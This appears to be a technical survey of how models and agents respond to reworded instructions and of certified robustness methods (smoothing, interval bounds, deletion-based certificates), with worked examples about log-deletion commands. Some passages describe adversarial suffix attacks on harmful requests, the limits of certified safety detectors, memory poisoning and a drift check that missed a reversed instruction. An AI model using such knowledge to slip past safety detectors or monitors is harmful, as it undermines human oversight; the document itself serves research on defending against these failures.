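Tang and colleagues trained a model with 27 billion parameters to reason in words about the camera images before each movement, and it completed 57.4% of the new tasks. This suggests that general reasoning models may follow instructions better than models trained to imitate demonstrations. The strongest general models can now control robots too. At their highest reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 80.6% and 76.2% on standard LIBERO. Both scored lower than π0.5, but their scores might drop less when the wording changes. This is a guess, because there seem to be no published results for them on reworded robot tasks.

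### A score that hides changes in both directions

Agents that use software also react to rewording. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 GAIA tasks, which require searching the web and working with files, and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. GPT-4o reworded each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and incomplete sentences.

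They measured prompt robustness as

R = min(accuracy on the new versions / accuracy on the originals, 1)

Scores varied widely between models, and the latest models generally did a little better. Several models lost much more on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because τ-bench tasks allow few valid sequences of actions, while on GAIA a small misreading can lead to a completely different search.

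The score R compares only average accuracy, so it can miss changes on individual tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60 of 100 tasks. After rewording, 15 of the successes become failures and 15 of the failures become successes. Accuracy is still 60%, so R is 1, the maximum, although the outcome changed on 30 tasks. Because R is capped at 1, it also doesn't show net improvements.

Such improvements are plausible because a new version can make a task easier. In one original question, the agent has to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located. In a new version, the agent is told that the tower is in France and only has to find the population of Paris. Gains like this can cancel out losses on other tasks.

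Comparing results task by task would avoid this. Let pₜ be the probability of success on the original version of task t, and qₜ the probability on a new version. With only two possible outcomes, the excess disagreement defined earlier for answers becomes (pₜ − qₜ)². Averaged over tasks, it is 0 if rewording never changes the chance of success. In the example above it is 0.30, assuming the agent always gets the same result on the same version. Rabanser and colleagues ran each original task five times, so their data should allow a rough estimate. It would need a correction for the large random variation between runs, since the agents often succeeded on one run and failed on another with identical instructions.

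### Wording or faulty tools?

Rabanser and colleagues also made tools fail and changed the format of their data. Most models lost little accuracy from either, so the researchers concluded that models handle technical failures well but remain vulnerable to wording. But in AgentNoiseBench, another test of agents that use tools, noise from tools did more damage than noise from users.

Part of the disagreement may come from how few faults reached the agents. In the code that Rabanser and colleagues describe, each tool call has a 20% chance of a fault. The testing software retries a faulty call up to three times, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, before it passes an error to the agent. The chance that a call ends in an error is therefore 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 2%. An agent that makes ten calls would usually see no errors, so the result is weak evidence that agents cope well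 with broken tools. The damage each kind of noise does depends on how much of it a benchmark adds, and there is no obvious way to equate a typing error with a failed call.

### When the actions have other names

The format changes included renaming tool inputs, such as from `reservation_id` to `reservationId`. This changes only the spelling and keeps the words, so most models unsurprisingly handled it.

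An older experiment changed the wording of Blocksworld, a toy problem in which a planner has to find a sequence of moves that produces a given arrangement of stackable blocks. Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues created Mystery Blocksworld by giving the actions unrelated names, such as "attack" for picking up a block and "feast" for lifting one block off another, while keeping the rules for when each action is possible and what it does. Conventional planning software is unaffected because it uses only the rules. In 2024, the group reported that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of ordinary Blocksworld problems but 52.8% of the renamed ones. That model is now more than two years old, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

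Whether this counts as excess sensitivity is debatable. The two versions are formally the same problem, and a perfect reasoner would solve both. But names normally carry information, and a reader is right to use it. "Feast" is worse than a meaningless label because it suggests the wrong action, and people would probably make more mistakes with it too. The drop therefore reflects both weak reasoning about the rules and a reasonable habit of trusting names.

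Relying on a tool's name usually helps an agent. A tool called `delete_file` probably deletes a file, and its documentation may be only a sentence long. An agent that ignored names would choose worse tools whenever the documentation was thin. But relying on names becomes dangerous when a tool's name doesn't match its effect. If a tool called `archive_logs` deletes old logs without keeping a copy, and its documentation says so, an agent that trusts the name will lose the logs even if it understood the user's instruction.

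## What a token-level certificate proves

Experiments can find failures but can't show that none remain, since an agent that handles 29 rewordings of an instruction correctly may still fail on the thirtieth. A token-level certificate can rule out failures, within limits, because it is a proof about every text in a stated set. Researchers usually certify a classifier, a model that gives each text one of a fixed set of labels. In the server example, suppose a classifier labels each instruction "delete old logs" or "delete recent logs".

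### The form of the guarantee

Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, write the guarantee as

f(x̄) = f(x) for every x̄ in B_r(x)

Here f(x) is the label of the original text x, and B_r(x) contains every text within r edits of x. A text's certified radius is the largest r for which a method can prove this statement. As with the inconsistency rate, the labels can all match and still be wrong. Researchers therefore also report certified accuracy, the share of test texts that the model labels correctly and that have a certified radius of at least a given size.

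A tester can rarely check every text in the set. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, about 850,000 texts lie within one edit of instruction A ("Delete the log files older than 30 days"), and more than 100 billion lie within two. A tester can try some of them, or search for the most damaging ones, but a search that finds none proves little. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) reports that attackers had defeated six of the nine defenses accepted at a major 2018 conference months before the conference took place.

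*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack as an upper bound on a model's robustness and a certificate as a lower bound. The gap between the two bounds can be wide. The paper's attack adds 20 tokens to a harmful request, and it failed on 62–88% of requests when the defense randomly altered the input. Chen, Wei and colleagues doubt that the defenses are this robust, because 20 tokens are enough to turn a harmful request into a harmless one. More likely, the randomness made it harder to find tokens that work.

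### Interval bound propagation

One way to cover a whole set at once is to calculate the range of values that each number inside the network can take. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) does this for an attacker who may replace every word with a similar one from a fixed list. If each word in a ten-word sentence has five substitutes, the sentence has 6¹⁰ versions, or about 60 million. Interval bound propagation covers all of them in one calculation:

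1. Look up the embeddings of each word and its substitutes. For every coordinate, record the smallest and the largest value. Together, these intervals form a box that contains all the embeddings.
2. Calculate the range of every number in the next layer. If a unit computes 2a − 3b, where a is between 1 and 2 and b is between 0 and 1, the result lies between 2·1 − 3·1 = −1 and 2·2 − 3·0 = 4.
3. Repeat this for each layer until the last, which gives a score for each label.
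4. Compare the scores. If the lowest possible score for the original label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no combination of substitutes can change the label.

The box also contains points that correspond to no word, but these can't make a certificate false. They only make it harder to obtain.

A bigger problem is that the ranges tend to grow from layer to layer, because the method treats numbers as independent even when they come from the same word. If a network subtracts a number between 0 and 1 from itself, the true result is always 0, but the calculated range is −1 to 1. In a deep network, the ranges for different labels may overlap on almost every text. Training can keep the ranges narrower by penalizing the worst error they allow.

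The 2019 paper worked out the formulas for LSTMs, an older type of language network, and for attention layers. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) used the same technique for changed characters, including some typos. But according to *SAFER* (2020), the certified methods of the time could not handle BERT, then a leading language model.

### Randomized smoothing

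*SAFER* used randomized smoothing instead, which needs no access to the inside of the model. It builds a new classifier around an existing one:

1. Make many copies of the text and alter each one at random.
2. Have the existing classifier label every copy.
3. Return the label with the most votes.
4. Calculate the certified radius from the winner's share of the votes.

This works because two texts that differ in only a few words produce many of the same altered copies, so their votes can't differ much. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the existing classifier on its own, so anyone who wants the protection has to take the vote every time.

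The type of alteration determines which edits the certificate covers. *SAFER* replaces words with random synonyms, so its certificate covers any number of swaps from its synonym table. With BERT, it reached a certified accuracy of 87.35% on IMDB film reviews.

Masking replaces random words with blanks. The resulting certificate covers a limited number of substitutions, but each new word can be anything. Because the blanks keep their positions, the proof applies only to texts of the same length. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) point out in *CERT-ED* that inserting a single word voids such a certificate. Their method deletes words and closes the gaps, so it also covers insertions and deletions.

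### How deletion gives a radius

Suppose the smoothing deletes each word independently with probability p, and instructions A and B differ only in their fifth word, which is "older" in A and "newer" in B. If we delete the same positions from a copy of each, the fifth word is gone with probability p. The two copies are then identical, so the existing classifier must give them the same label. The labels therefore differ with probability at most 1 − p.

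If r words differ, all of them disappear with probability pʳ. Let m be the share of the original's copies that receive the winning label. For the changed text, this share is at least

m − (1 − pʳ)

With two labels, the winner stays the same as long as this is above 1/2. RS-Del, the first of three deletion methods from the same research group, has the same bound, and solving it for r gives the certified radius:

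r = ⌊log(3/2 − m) / log p⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. CERT-ED, the second method, extends this to more than two labels. An edit can then move votes from the winner to the runner-up, so the winner's lead must exceed 2(1 − pʳ).

Take p = 0.7 and suppose that 95% of the copies of A receive the label "delete old logs". After one substitution, the share is still at least 0.95 − 0.3 = 0.65. After two, the bound is 0.95 − 0.51 = 0.44, which is below one half, so the radius is 1. Since B is one substitution away, the certificate proves that the smoothed classifier also labels B "delete old logs", which is wrong. A better model wouldn't increase the radius, because even if every copy of A received the right label, the bound after two substitutions would be 0.49.

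Instruction C ("Remove every log that was last written more than 30 days ago") is eight edits from A. A radius of 8 requires p⁸ to be above 0.55, so p must be about 0.93. Copies of A then keep an average of 0.6 of its eight words, and more than half of them are empty. The winning label could get 95% of the votes only if the existing classifier labeled an empty text "delete old logs". The smoothed classifier would then give this label to every text of up to eight words, because all of them are within eight edits of A.

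Insertions need a slightly different calculation. If someone adds s words, all of them disappear with probability pˢ, and what remains is an ordinary altered copy of the original. The winner's share is then at least pˢm. If the same person also substitutes r words, it is at least pˢ(m − 1 + pʳ). A similar argument works for removed words:

| Edits | The winner's share is at least | Radius if m = 0.95 and p = 0.7 |
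|---|---|---|
| r substitutions | m − 1 + pʳ | 1 |
| s insertions | pˢm | 1 |
| t deletions | (m − 1 + pᵗ) / pᵗ | 6 |
| r edits of any kind | m − 1 + pʳ | 1 |

(RS-Del counts edits from the changed text back to the original, so its formulas list an attacker's insertions as deletions.)

The certificate covers the removal of any six words from A, since the votes already come from heavily shortened texts. Substitutions are the worst case, so the substitution formula is safe for any mixture of edits. The exact formula for a mixture can require a lower p, but often only slightly lower. Getting from A to C takes four substitutions and four insertions, and the exact formula for that mixture lowers the required p only from 0.928 to 0.925.

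Calculating m exactly would mean labeling every possible copy, and their number doubles with each word in the text. CERT-ED instead labels a sample of 1,000 copies to choose the winner and another 4,000 to estimate m, then takes the lower end of a confidence interval. If 95% of the 4,000 copies agree, it uses about 0.94 for m. The certificate holds with a probability of at least 95% here, so a small share of certificates may be wrong.

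On five datasets, CERT-ED's median radius ranged from 2 words, for news items averaging 38 words, to 8 words, for a collection of satirical and real news articles averaging 385 words. Film reviews also had a median of 2, although they average 231 words, and their accuracy fell the most, from 93.5% to 88.3%. The researchers suggest that single words such as "not" matter more in reviews.

### AdaptDel: deleting more from longer texts

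A long text can usually lose a larger share of its words before its label becomes unclear. AdaptDel, the group's third method, makes use of this by raising the deletion rate with the length n:

p(n) = max(p_min, 1 − k/n)

Long texts therefore keep about k words on average. For the film reviews, p_min was 90% and k was 23, so a 200-word review lost 90% of its words and a 1,000-word review lost 97.7%. The proof becomes harder because inserting one word changes the deletion rate for all the others, so the method checks every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions at each radius. A variant, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and searches for the best number of words to keep in each group.

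The table shows accuracy on unedited texts, followed by the average certified radius in words. Misclassified texts count as having a radius of 0.

| Task (average length) | No smoothing | CERT-ED | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star ratings of Yelp reviews (134 words) | 69.3% | 58.6%, 0.75 | 57.0%, 0.99 | 56.2%, 0.77 |
| Positive or negative film reviews (231) | 93.5% | 88.3%, 2.35 | 88.0%, 2.86 | 88.1%, 2.77 |
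| Spam (228) | 98.0% | 97.8%, 5.03 | 97.7%, 6.25 | 96.9%, 12.35 |
| Unreliable news (270) | 99.2% | 98.2%, 4.94 | 97.9%, 5.65 | 95.1%, 10.69 |

Compared with CERT-ED, AdaptDel+ roughly doubles the radius for spam and unreliable news but lowers accuracy by 1 to 3 points. A radius of 12 words is about 5% of an average email in the spam dataset. The Yelp results are much weaker. Smoothing lowers accuracy by 11 to 13 points, and the median review has a radius of 0. The five possible ratings are probably part of the reason, since a few words can separate a four-star review from a five-star one.

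Each certificate takes 5,000 runs of the existing classifier. The classifier here was RoBERTa, a small and fairly old language model, and certifying one text took about 2 to 4 seconds on an A100, a powerful AI chip. Making 5,000 calls to a large language model to certify a single instruction would be slow and expensive. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) tries to reduce the computation with "proxy certificates", which it compares with a smoothing procedure that needs about 2,000 runs. But its guarantees are marginal, which usually means they hold on average over many texts, not for each text separately.

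### CluCERT: certifying a large language model

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, applied smoothing to GPT-3.5, which they could only reach through its public interface. Their method covers word substitutions:

1. A language model ranks the words in the input by importance, and the method keeps a fixed number of them.
2. The method makes 1,000 copies of the shortened text and replaces randomly chosen words with synonyms from a dictionary and similar sources.
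3. It computes an embedding for each copy, groups the copies by similarity and discards those outside the largest group.
4. GPT-3.5 labels the remaining copies, and the vote determines the answer and the radius.

The CluCERT paper tested 2,000 examples from each of three datasets. CluCERT's average radius was 1.58 words for classifying the sentiment of short sentences, 3.51 for classifying news topics and 1.16 for school mathematics problems, where the "label" is the final number. Plain masking, applied to the same shortened inputs, gave 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80. CluCERT was also about 6.8 times as fast as an earlier method that used a language model to fill in the masked words.

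These radii may not be proven, for two reasons. First, the radius counts changes to the shortened text, but a single edit to the full text could change which words survive the first step, and so change several words of the shortened text at once. Second, the bound includes a factor γ, which measures how often a changed word alters the label. The proof defines γ as the worst case over all possible changes, but in practice Wang and colleagues set it to the winning label's share of the votes, which requires an independence assumption that they don't prove.

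The synonyms cause a more basic problem. The deletion argument works because copies of A and B become identical once the words that differ are deleted. CluCERT instead replaces a word with one of its own synonyms, so a copy of A might contain "elder" where the matching copy of B contains "fresher", but the proof assumes the two copies are identical. Discarding copies before the vote creates a similar problem, because the proof bounds the share among all copies, while the method measures it only among those it kept. The reported radii may still be useful estimates of stability, but they are weaker than the guarantees from deletion.

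### Certifying a safety detector

Chen and colleagues instead certified whether a safety detector flags a request as harmful. Their detectors were language models instructed to judge requests. The smoothing makes copies of the request, masking each token with probability β or replacing it with a random one, and a second model repairs each copy before the detector reads it. For masking, the bound is the same as for deletion. If the detector flags a share m of the copies, it still flags a share of at least m − (1 − βʳ) after r token substitutions in the request.

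With β = 0.1, the average radius for GPT-4o across 50 harmful requests was 2.00 tokens with masking and 2.02 with random replacement. For Vicuna-7B, a smaller and older model, it was about 1 token.

These radii depend on a very low threshold. The smoothed detector flags a request if the share of its copies flagged is at least 0.000046, or about one in 22,000. One substitution can lower the bound on that share by 90 percentage points and two can lower it by 99, so a majority vote would give no certificate. Chen and colleagues confirm that the average radius falls to zero at a threshold of 0.1 or 0.5. Even at their low threshold, a radius of 2 with masking requires the detector to flag just over 99% of the copies, and even a perfect detector can't reach a radius above 4.

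The guarantee also covers only one kind of error. It ensures that harmful requests stay flagged, so a detector that flagged everything would satisfy it at any radius. Chen and colleagues used harmless prompts to choose the threshold, but they did not estimate the false-alarm rate on a separate set. That rate matters a great deal when a single alarm among 22,000 copies is enough to flag a request.

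Each request took a million copies. Most of those copies may be unnecessary, since recalculating the results for 10,000 copies only lowered the average radius with masking from 1.64 to 1.39.

Another experiment kept the first ten tokens of a request fixed, added padding at the end, and smoothed everything after the fixed part, to resemble attacks that append text to a request. With Llama-3-8B and masking, the average radius was 3.87 tokens at β = 0.1, 6.57 at 0.25 and 12.35 at 0.5. At β = 1 it was infinite, because the smoothed part is then fully masked and can't affect the detector's verdict. A large radius can therefore mean that a classifier is ignoring its input. The radii also count only substitutions within the smoothed region, so they don't cover added text of arbitrary length.

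### What such certificates are good for

The guarantee is most useful when a text is long and a few edits, such as typos, rarely change its correct label. A misspelled word counts as one substitution, however many letters are wrong, and a missing space counts as two edits because two words become one. A radius of 6 on a 228-word email covers several typing errors anywhere in the message, including ones no tester thought of.

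The same applies to limited tampering. A spam message is still spam after the spammer adds a few innocent words, so a filter should still flag it. RS-Del was designed to detect malicious software, where the "words" are the bytes of a program file. The researchers found that 83% of matches from a widely used set of detection rules depended on fewer than 128 bytes, so an attacker could often escape a rule by editing those bytes. Their smoothed detector had a certified accuracy of 91% against any 128 edits. Checking that many edits by brute force would have taken more than 10³⁰⁸ runs of the model.

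*SMSR* (2026) adapts the masking argument to an agent's memory, which stores notes from earlier sessions and retrieves those most similar to a new request. The argument now applies to whole notes instead of words, and the attacker controls a limited number of the notes the agent might retrieve. Limiting the number of edits makes more sense here than for an instruction, because the defender wants planted notes to have no influence, whatever they contain.

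Smoothing can also help against attacks that go beyond the certified radius. On 200 film reviews, an attack that replaces important words lowered AdaptDel's accuracy from 86.5% to 57.5%. The same attack lowered the accuracy of a model trained on adversarial examples, which had no certificate, from 94% to 6%. But the model without a certificate did better against two attacks that can insert words, with 73% and 73.5% accuracy to AdaptDel's 66% and 66.5%.

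In the clearest cases, the classifier chooses from a short list of labels, so thousands of altered copies of an input can receive the same label. An agent could use such a classifier to filter spam from incoming email before reading it. The messages would be long enough to classify even with many words deleted, and changing a few words would seldom turn spam into something the user wants. An eight-word command to delete files is too short to stay clear after that much deletion, and changing a few words could easily make it a different command.

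## Why nearby texts are not texts with the same meaning

A token-level certificate covers every text within a certain number of edits of the original, whatever those texts mean. For short instructions, these are not exactly the texts that ask for the same thing as the original, so the certificate does not guarantee anything about meaning. Allowing more or fewer edits does not fix the mismatch.

### Alignment between a distance and an oracle

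Tramèr and colleagues define the missing condition. A distance is aligned with an oracle O if, for every input x and any two other inputs x₁ and x₂,

if O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x), then dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂)

The condition is that every text that calls for the same response as x is closer to x than any text that calls for a different one, so a single exception breaks it.

The three server instructions violate this condition twice. B, which asks for the opposite of A, is one edit from A, while C, which restates A, is eight edits away. C is also eight edits from B, although it should be strictly closer to A.

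Exceptions like these are easy to produce. *Sentence Smith* (2025), which describes a tool for making controlled edits to sentences, starts from the paraphrases "The snake bites the tiger" and "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent", which are eight edits apart. Swapping the animals in the first sentence gives "The tiger bites the snake", which uses the same words and is only two edits away.

### Too small or too large

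Let ε*(x) be the distance from x to the nearest input that calls for a different response. For A, counted in words, ε* is 1, because of B. If a classifier labels A correctly, a certificate for A has these consequences:

| Certified radius | B ("newer") | C (the restatement) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| 1 to 7 | Guaranteed the wrong response | No guarantee |
| 8 or more | Guaranteed the wrong response | Guaranteed the right response |

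A radius of 0 covers only A itself, so it excludes even "Delete the log files older than thirty days", which is also one edit away.

The two kinds of failure in the table differ in severity. The classifier may still respond correctly to C without a guarantee, but a radius of 1 or more at A proves that it gets B wrong. A classifier that gets A, B and C right therefore has a true radius of 0 at A, and better certification methods cannot raise it.

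A long text, such as a spam email, may have an ε* of dozens of edits, in which case a certified radius of a few words is safe. But the certification method only calculates the radius within which the model's label stays the same. Checking whether that radius is below ε* requires an oracle to determine where the correct label changes.

### A perfect distance would already solve the task

Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a perfectly aligned distance is as hard as solving the task itself. Someone who had such a distance could keep one example of each possible response, say A for "delete old logs" and B for "delete recent logs", and give every new instruction the response of the nearest example. This procedure, a nearest-neighbor classifier, would never make a mistake, because by the definition of alignment the nearest example always has the right response. With edit distance, it fails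 on C because A and B are equally far from it.

Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier can define an aligned distance by setting it to 0 when two inputs get the same label and 1 when they don't.

The result doesn't rule out a distance that is accurate for most inputs, or for the limited range of instructions that one agent receives. But it does show that changing the distance shifts the difficulty to the new distance. A certificate based on a learned distance is only as reliable as that distance is at measuring differences in meaning, which nobody has certified.

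### Digits that changed inside the certified limit

Tramèr and colleagues also used images of handwritten digits to test what happens when a certified radius is too large. Another group had proved that its model would label at least 87% of the test images correctly after any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The proof assumed that such changes never turn one digit into another.

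To make images that violate this assumption, an automated method took a digit and looked for a similar training image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts. It then moved the pixels of the first image toward the second without exceeding the limit. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand. A panel of people labeled the results:

| | Automated (100 images) | Hand-edited (50 images) |
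|---|---|---|
| At least 70% of the panel saw the same new digit | 37% | 88% |
| The certified model agreed with the panel | 63% | 12% |

The model did much worse on changed digits than the 63% (60% in the paper's introduction) suggests, because that figure includes the many automated images in which people still saw the original digit. The model kept the original label for 96 of the 100 images, so it must have kept it for at least 33 of the 37 that had become a different digit. On the hand-edited images, its 12% was close to the 10% expected from random guessing.

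The proof correctly guaranteed that the model would keep the original label, but that label was no longer right for many images within the limit.

Defenses against small pixel changes also seem to make this failure more common. On the automatically generated images that people read as a new digit, an ordinary model matched the human label 51% of the time, while five defended models matched it 8% to 27% of the time. Some of the five defenses weren't built for changes of this kind or size. Training against smaller changes didn't solve the problem, since a model trained to resist changes of up to 0.2 still did worse than an ordinary model on images changed by 0.3 or more. Rotating and shifting the training images helped, but models trained against large changes still did worse than the ordinary one.

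Standard tests don't reveal the problem because the dataset contains almost no images near the border between two digits. A model can then rely on a clue that predicts the label in the dataset without defining it. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in this dataset, even when every pixel changes by 0.4. Narrow training data can have the same effect in text.

### What carries over to text

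The definition of alignment and the proof about nearest neighbors work for any kind of input, so they apply to instructions without modification. The percentages come from small images with ten possible labels, so they don't apply directly.

Text is harder than images in one respect, because it has no equivalent of a tiny change to a pixel. Even a one-word edit can reverse the meaning.

Text is easier in another respect, because a certificate can limit which words may replace which. A certificate for swaps from a synonym table, like the one in *SAFER*, doesn't cover B unless the table lists "newer" as a synonym of "older". It also doesn't cover C, because C has a different number of words. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska give a similar example from film reviews. A model that is robust around "the movie was good" will handle "the film was nice", but may not handle "an enjoyable thriller".

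Synonym tables can also be wrong. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) tested whether *SAFER*'s training method causes the same problem in text that Tramèr and colleagues found in images. The tests used BERT and RoBERTa on a task where the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. One attack replaced any number of words with synonyms and succeeded if the model changed its answer. The other replaced a single word with its opposite and succeeded if the model kept its answer.

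| Training | BERT: synonym attack succeeds | BERT: antonym attack succeeds | RoBERTa: synonym | RoBERTa: antonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37% | 57% | 31% | 56% |
| Adversarial examples (A2T) | 22% | 57% | 20% | 57% |
| *SAFER* | 11% | 63% | 10% | 67% |
| Balanced | 26% | 34% | 28% | 33% |

*SAFER* training greatly reduced excess sensitivity to synonyms but worsened excess invariance to antonyms. A likely reason is that Chen and colleagues took the synonyms from each word's nearest neighbors in an embedding space. Opposites often lie close together in that space, so the models may have learned to treat some of them as equivalent.

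The trade-off was not inevitable, however. A2T, which trains a model on successful attacks, reduced the success of synonym attacks by more than a third and left that of antonym attacks almost unchanged. The balanced method, which Chen and colleagues introduced, adds a penalty to the usual training objective. In one version it is

α·d(x, x_s) + β·max(0, m − d(x, x_a))

where x_s is the text with synonyms, x_a is the text with an antonym, and d is the distance between the model's internal representations of two texts. The first term pulls the synonym version toward the original, and the second pushes the antonym version away until it is at least m from it. In effect, this trains the model to have a better-aligned distance. Both attacks then succeeded less often than after ordinary training, with no loss of accuracy, though the protection against synonyms was much weaker than *SAFER*'s.

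These results probably overstate both failures somewhat, because some synonym swaps change the right answer and some antonym swaps don't. The balanced method also trained on the same kind of antonym swaps as the test, so it may help less with other reversals, such as an added "not" or two swapped names.

### Robustness to a linguistic rule

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska propose giving up distance altogether. In its place they use a linguistic rule R, which turns a text s into a set of new texts that all still belong to the task. A rule for simple negation might turn "the movie was good" into "the movie was not good", "a bad film" and "it is false that the movie is good". Let p be the model's performance on the task, from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect, and let p′ be its performance on the new texts. The model is semantically robust to the rule, within a tolerance τ, if

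average of p′ over R(s) ≥ p − τ

An agent passes if it responds correctly to each new text, however many edits produced it, so its output has to change when the meaning does. It would pass by deleting the recent logs if a rule swapped "older" and "newer" and turned A into B, and by deleting the old logs if a rule restated the request and turned A into C.

But this is weaker than a certificate because it concerns an average, so a model can be robust within a tolerance of 0.05 and still reverse the occasional instruction. Somebody also has to write the rules and determine the right answer for every text the rules produce. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska used templates such as "This [type] movie is not [very] [bad]", where a program fills in the bracketed words and the label is already known.

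They used these templates to compare ordinary networks with networks trained by interval bound propagation to resist small changes in word embeddings. The networks classified film reviews as positive or negative. The table shows the average accuracy of 20 networks of each type on the template sentences, where guessing would give 50%:

| | Fully connected, ordinary | Interval bounds (ε = 0.001 / 0.01) | Convolutional, ordinary | Interval bounds (ε = 0.001 / 0.01) |
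|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 40% | 39% / 42% | 38% | 50% / 47% |
| Mixed sentiment | 47% | 29% / 28% | 48% | 54% / 45% |
| Sarcasm | 51% | 43% / 44% | 48% | 64% / 17% |

Mixed-sentiment sentences contain both praise and criticism but have a clear overall verdict. Robust training made the fully connected networks much worse on these sentences and barely improved their handling of negation. The convolutional networks improved on negation, but only to about chance. Their sarcasm scores varied so much between networks that the 64% and the 17% mean little. Results on a second set of sentences, collected by other researchers, were similarly mixed.

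This is good evidence that training a network to resist small changes to embeddings doesn't teach it to handle negation. It is weaker evidence that such training does harm, because the ordinary networks couldn't do these tasks either. All of these networks were tiny, with about 40,000 parameters. BERT, which was pretrained on a large body of text but had no robustness training, scored 79% on negation, 70% on mixed sentiment and 85% on sarcasm, although it was about as accurate as the small networks on ordinary reviews.

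### Measuring distance between embeddings

A certificate could replace edit distance, which is arguably a crude measure, with the distance between sentence embeddings, which developers train to reflect meaning. Contradictory sentences often have very similar embeddings, so this distance can separate them from paraphrases only if the embeddings of paraphrases are closer still.

Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, proposes a test of this for a single text x. First, make one list of edits that preserve the meaning and another of edits that change it. The selective gap is then

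Δ²(x) = (smallest ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖² among the meaning-changing edits) − (largest ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖² among the meaning-preserving edits)

where E is the embedding. If the gap is positive, the nearest meaning-changing edit is farther away than the farthest meaning-preserving one, and a radius between the two separates them. This is the alignment condition of Tramèr and colleagues, applied to one text and two finite lists. Adding edits to either list can only shrink the gap, so a positive result holds only for the lists somebody tried.

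Koomullil, of the company Ascendr, used questions and paragraphs from HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark. GPT-5 wrote 25 paraphrases of each text and 15 versions that changed its meaning. Three other language models checked them, and their judgments agreed closely.

| | 209 questions (10–20 tokens) | 64 paragraphs (about 110 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive gap, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large | 30% | 100% |
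| Positive gap, all-mpnet-base-v2 (an open model) | 20% | 98% |
| Median gap, OpenAI's model | −0.07 | +0.39 |

For most of the short questions, then, no radius separates the two lists. Instructions to agents are often about as short. The result also depends on the kinds of edits. When the only rewordings were changes of spacing, capitals or punctuation and the only meaning changes were swapped names, the gap was positive for 97% of the questions with OpenAI's model. With full paraphrases and a single changed attribute, such as a date, this fell to 45%. The server example is closest to this hard case, since C is a full paraphrase and B changes one attribute. (Koomullil made this breakdown after seeing the main results, so it is exploratory.)

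The paragraph results may be weaker evidence for embedding distance than they appear, because the gap is so large. These embeddings have length 1, so the squared distance between two of them is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. A gap of 0.39 therefore means that even the closest meaning-changing version had a cosine similarity of at most 0.81 with the original. Changing one word in a 110-token paragraph would normally move an embedding much less than that. GPT-5 probably rewrote more than a minimal reversal requires, and the checkers judged whether the meaning had changed, not how small the edit was. If it did rewrite more, the experiment doesn't show that embeddings can detect one reversed condition in a long document.

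Koomullil also derives a guarantee that doesn't need a positive gap. If no paraphrase on the list moves the embedding by more than R, then none changes the text's similarity to any document by more than R. This bound is correct but too loose to help much with retrieval. Paraphrasing changed the ten best search results 81–85% of the time for questions and 63–73% of the time for paragraphs, and the bound poorly predicted which paraphrases would change them.

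### Holding the amount of rewording constant

Embeddings may do badly here because paraphrases usually change more words than reversals do. Frias tested this by comparing reversals and paraphrases with the same word overlap, and the reversals moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons. The two best of the nine embedding setups ranked a random paraphrase as closer to the original than a random reversal about 80–90% of the time. So embeddings do contain information about meaning, and some models' embeddings contain much more than others.

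*Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri, 2026) kept the size of the edit constant by inserting a single word, either "not" or an article such as "the", into English and Dutch sentences. On short descriptions of job skills, one Dutch model separated the two edits almost completely, with a 2% overlap between their distributions of similarity scores. With FastText, an older method, sentences with an added "not" stayed closer to the original than those with an added article. The words were inserted at random positions, so many of the sentences were ungrammatical, which may explain some of the effect.

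In practice, the amount of rewording varies. When Frias compared typical reversals of meaning with typical restatements, the reversal moved the embedding less than the restatement did in all 180 cases. A safety check from a real agent system, which used a similarity threshold to decide whether a rewritten instruction had drifted from the original, caught none of 56 changes of meaning. One missed change turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug", at a cosine similarity of 0.96. Frias then tried correcting for word overlap. The correction reached a balanced accuracy of 75% on the sentences used to fit it but 53% on sentences from a separate writing session, where guessing gives 50%. These tests were small, but they suggest that a threshold tuned on one set of paraphrases may fail on another.

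### Distances inside a language model

A language model's internal representations might measure the distance between texts better than a separate embedding model does. Two studies from late 2026 seem to disagree about this.

*Invariant Atoms* (Ahtesham and Zhong, 2026) searched the internal representations of seven models for directions that respond to changes of meaning but not to rewording, using 1,400 sentences and about 45 variants of each. For each change of meaning, it measured the squared movement along the directions it found and divided this by the average for rewordings of the same sentence. The mean ratio was between 1.05 and 2.05, depending on the model, so changes of meaning had the larger effect along these directions. Along random directions, the mean ratio was between 0.57 and 0.86. Random directions capture roughly the same share of any movement, so this suggests that rewording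 moved the representations farther overall than changing the meaning did.

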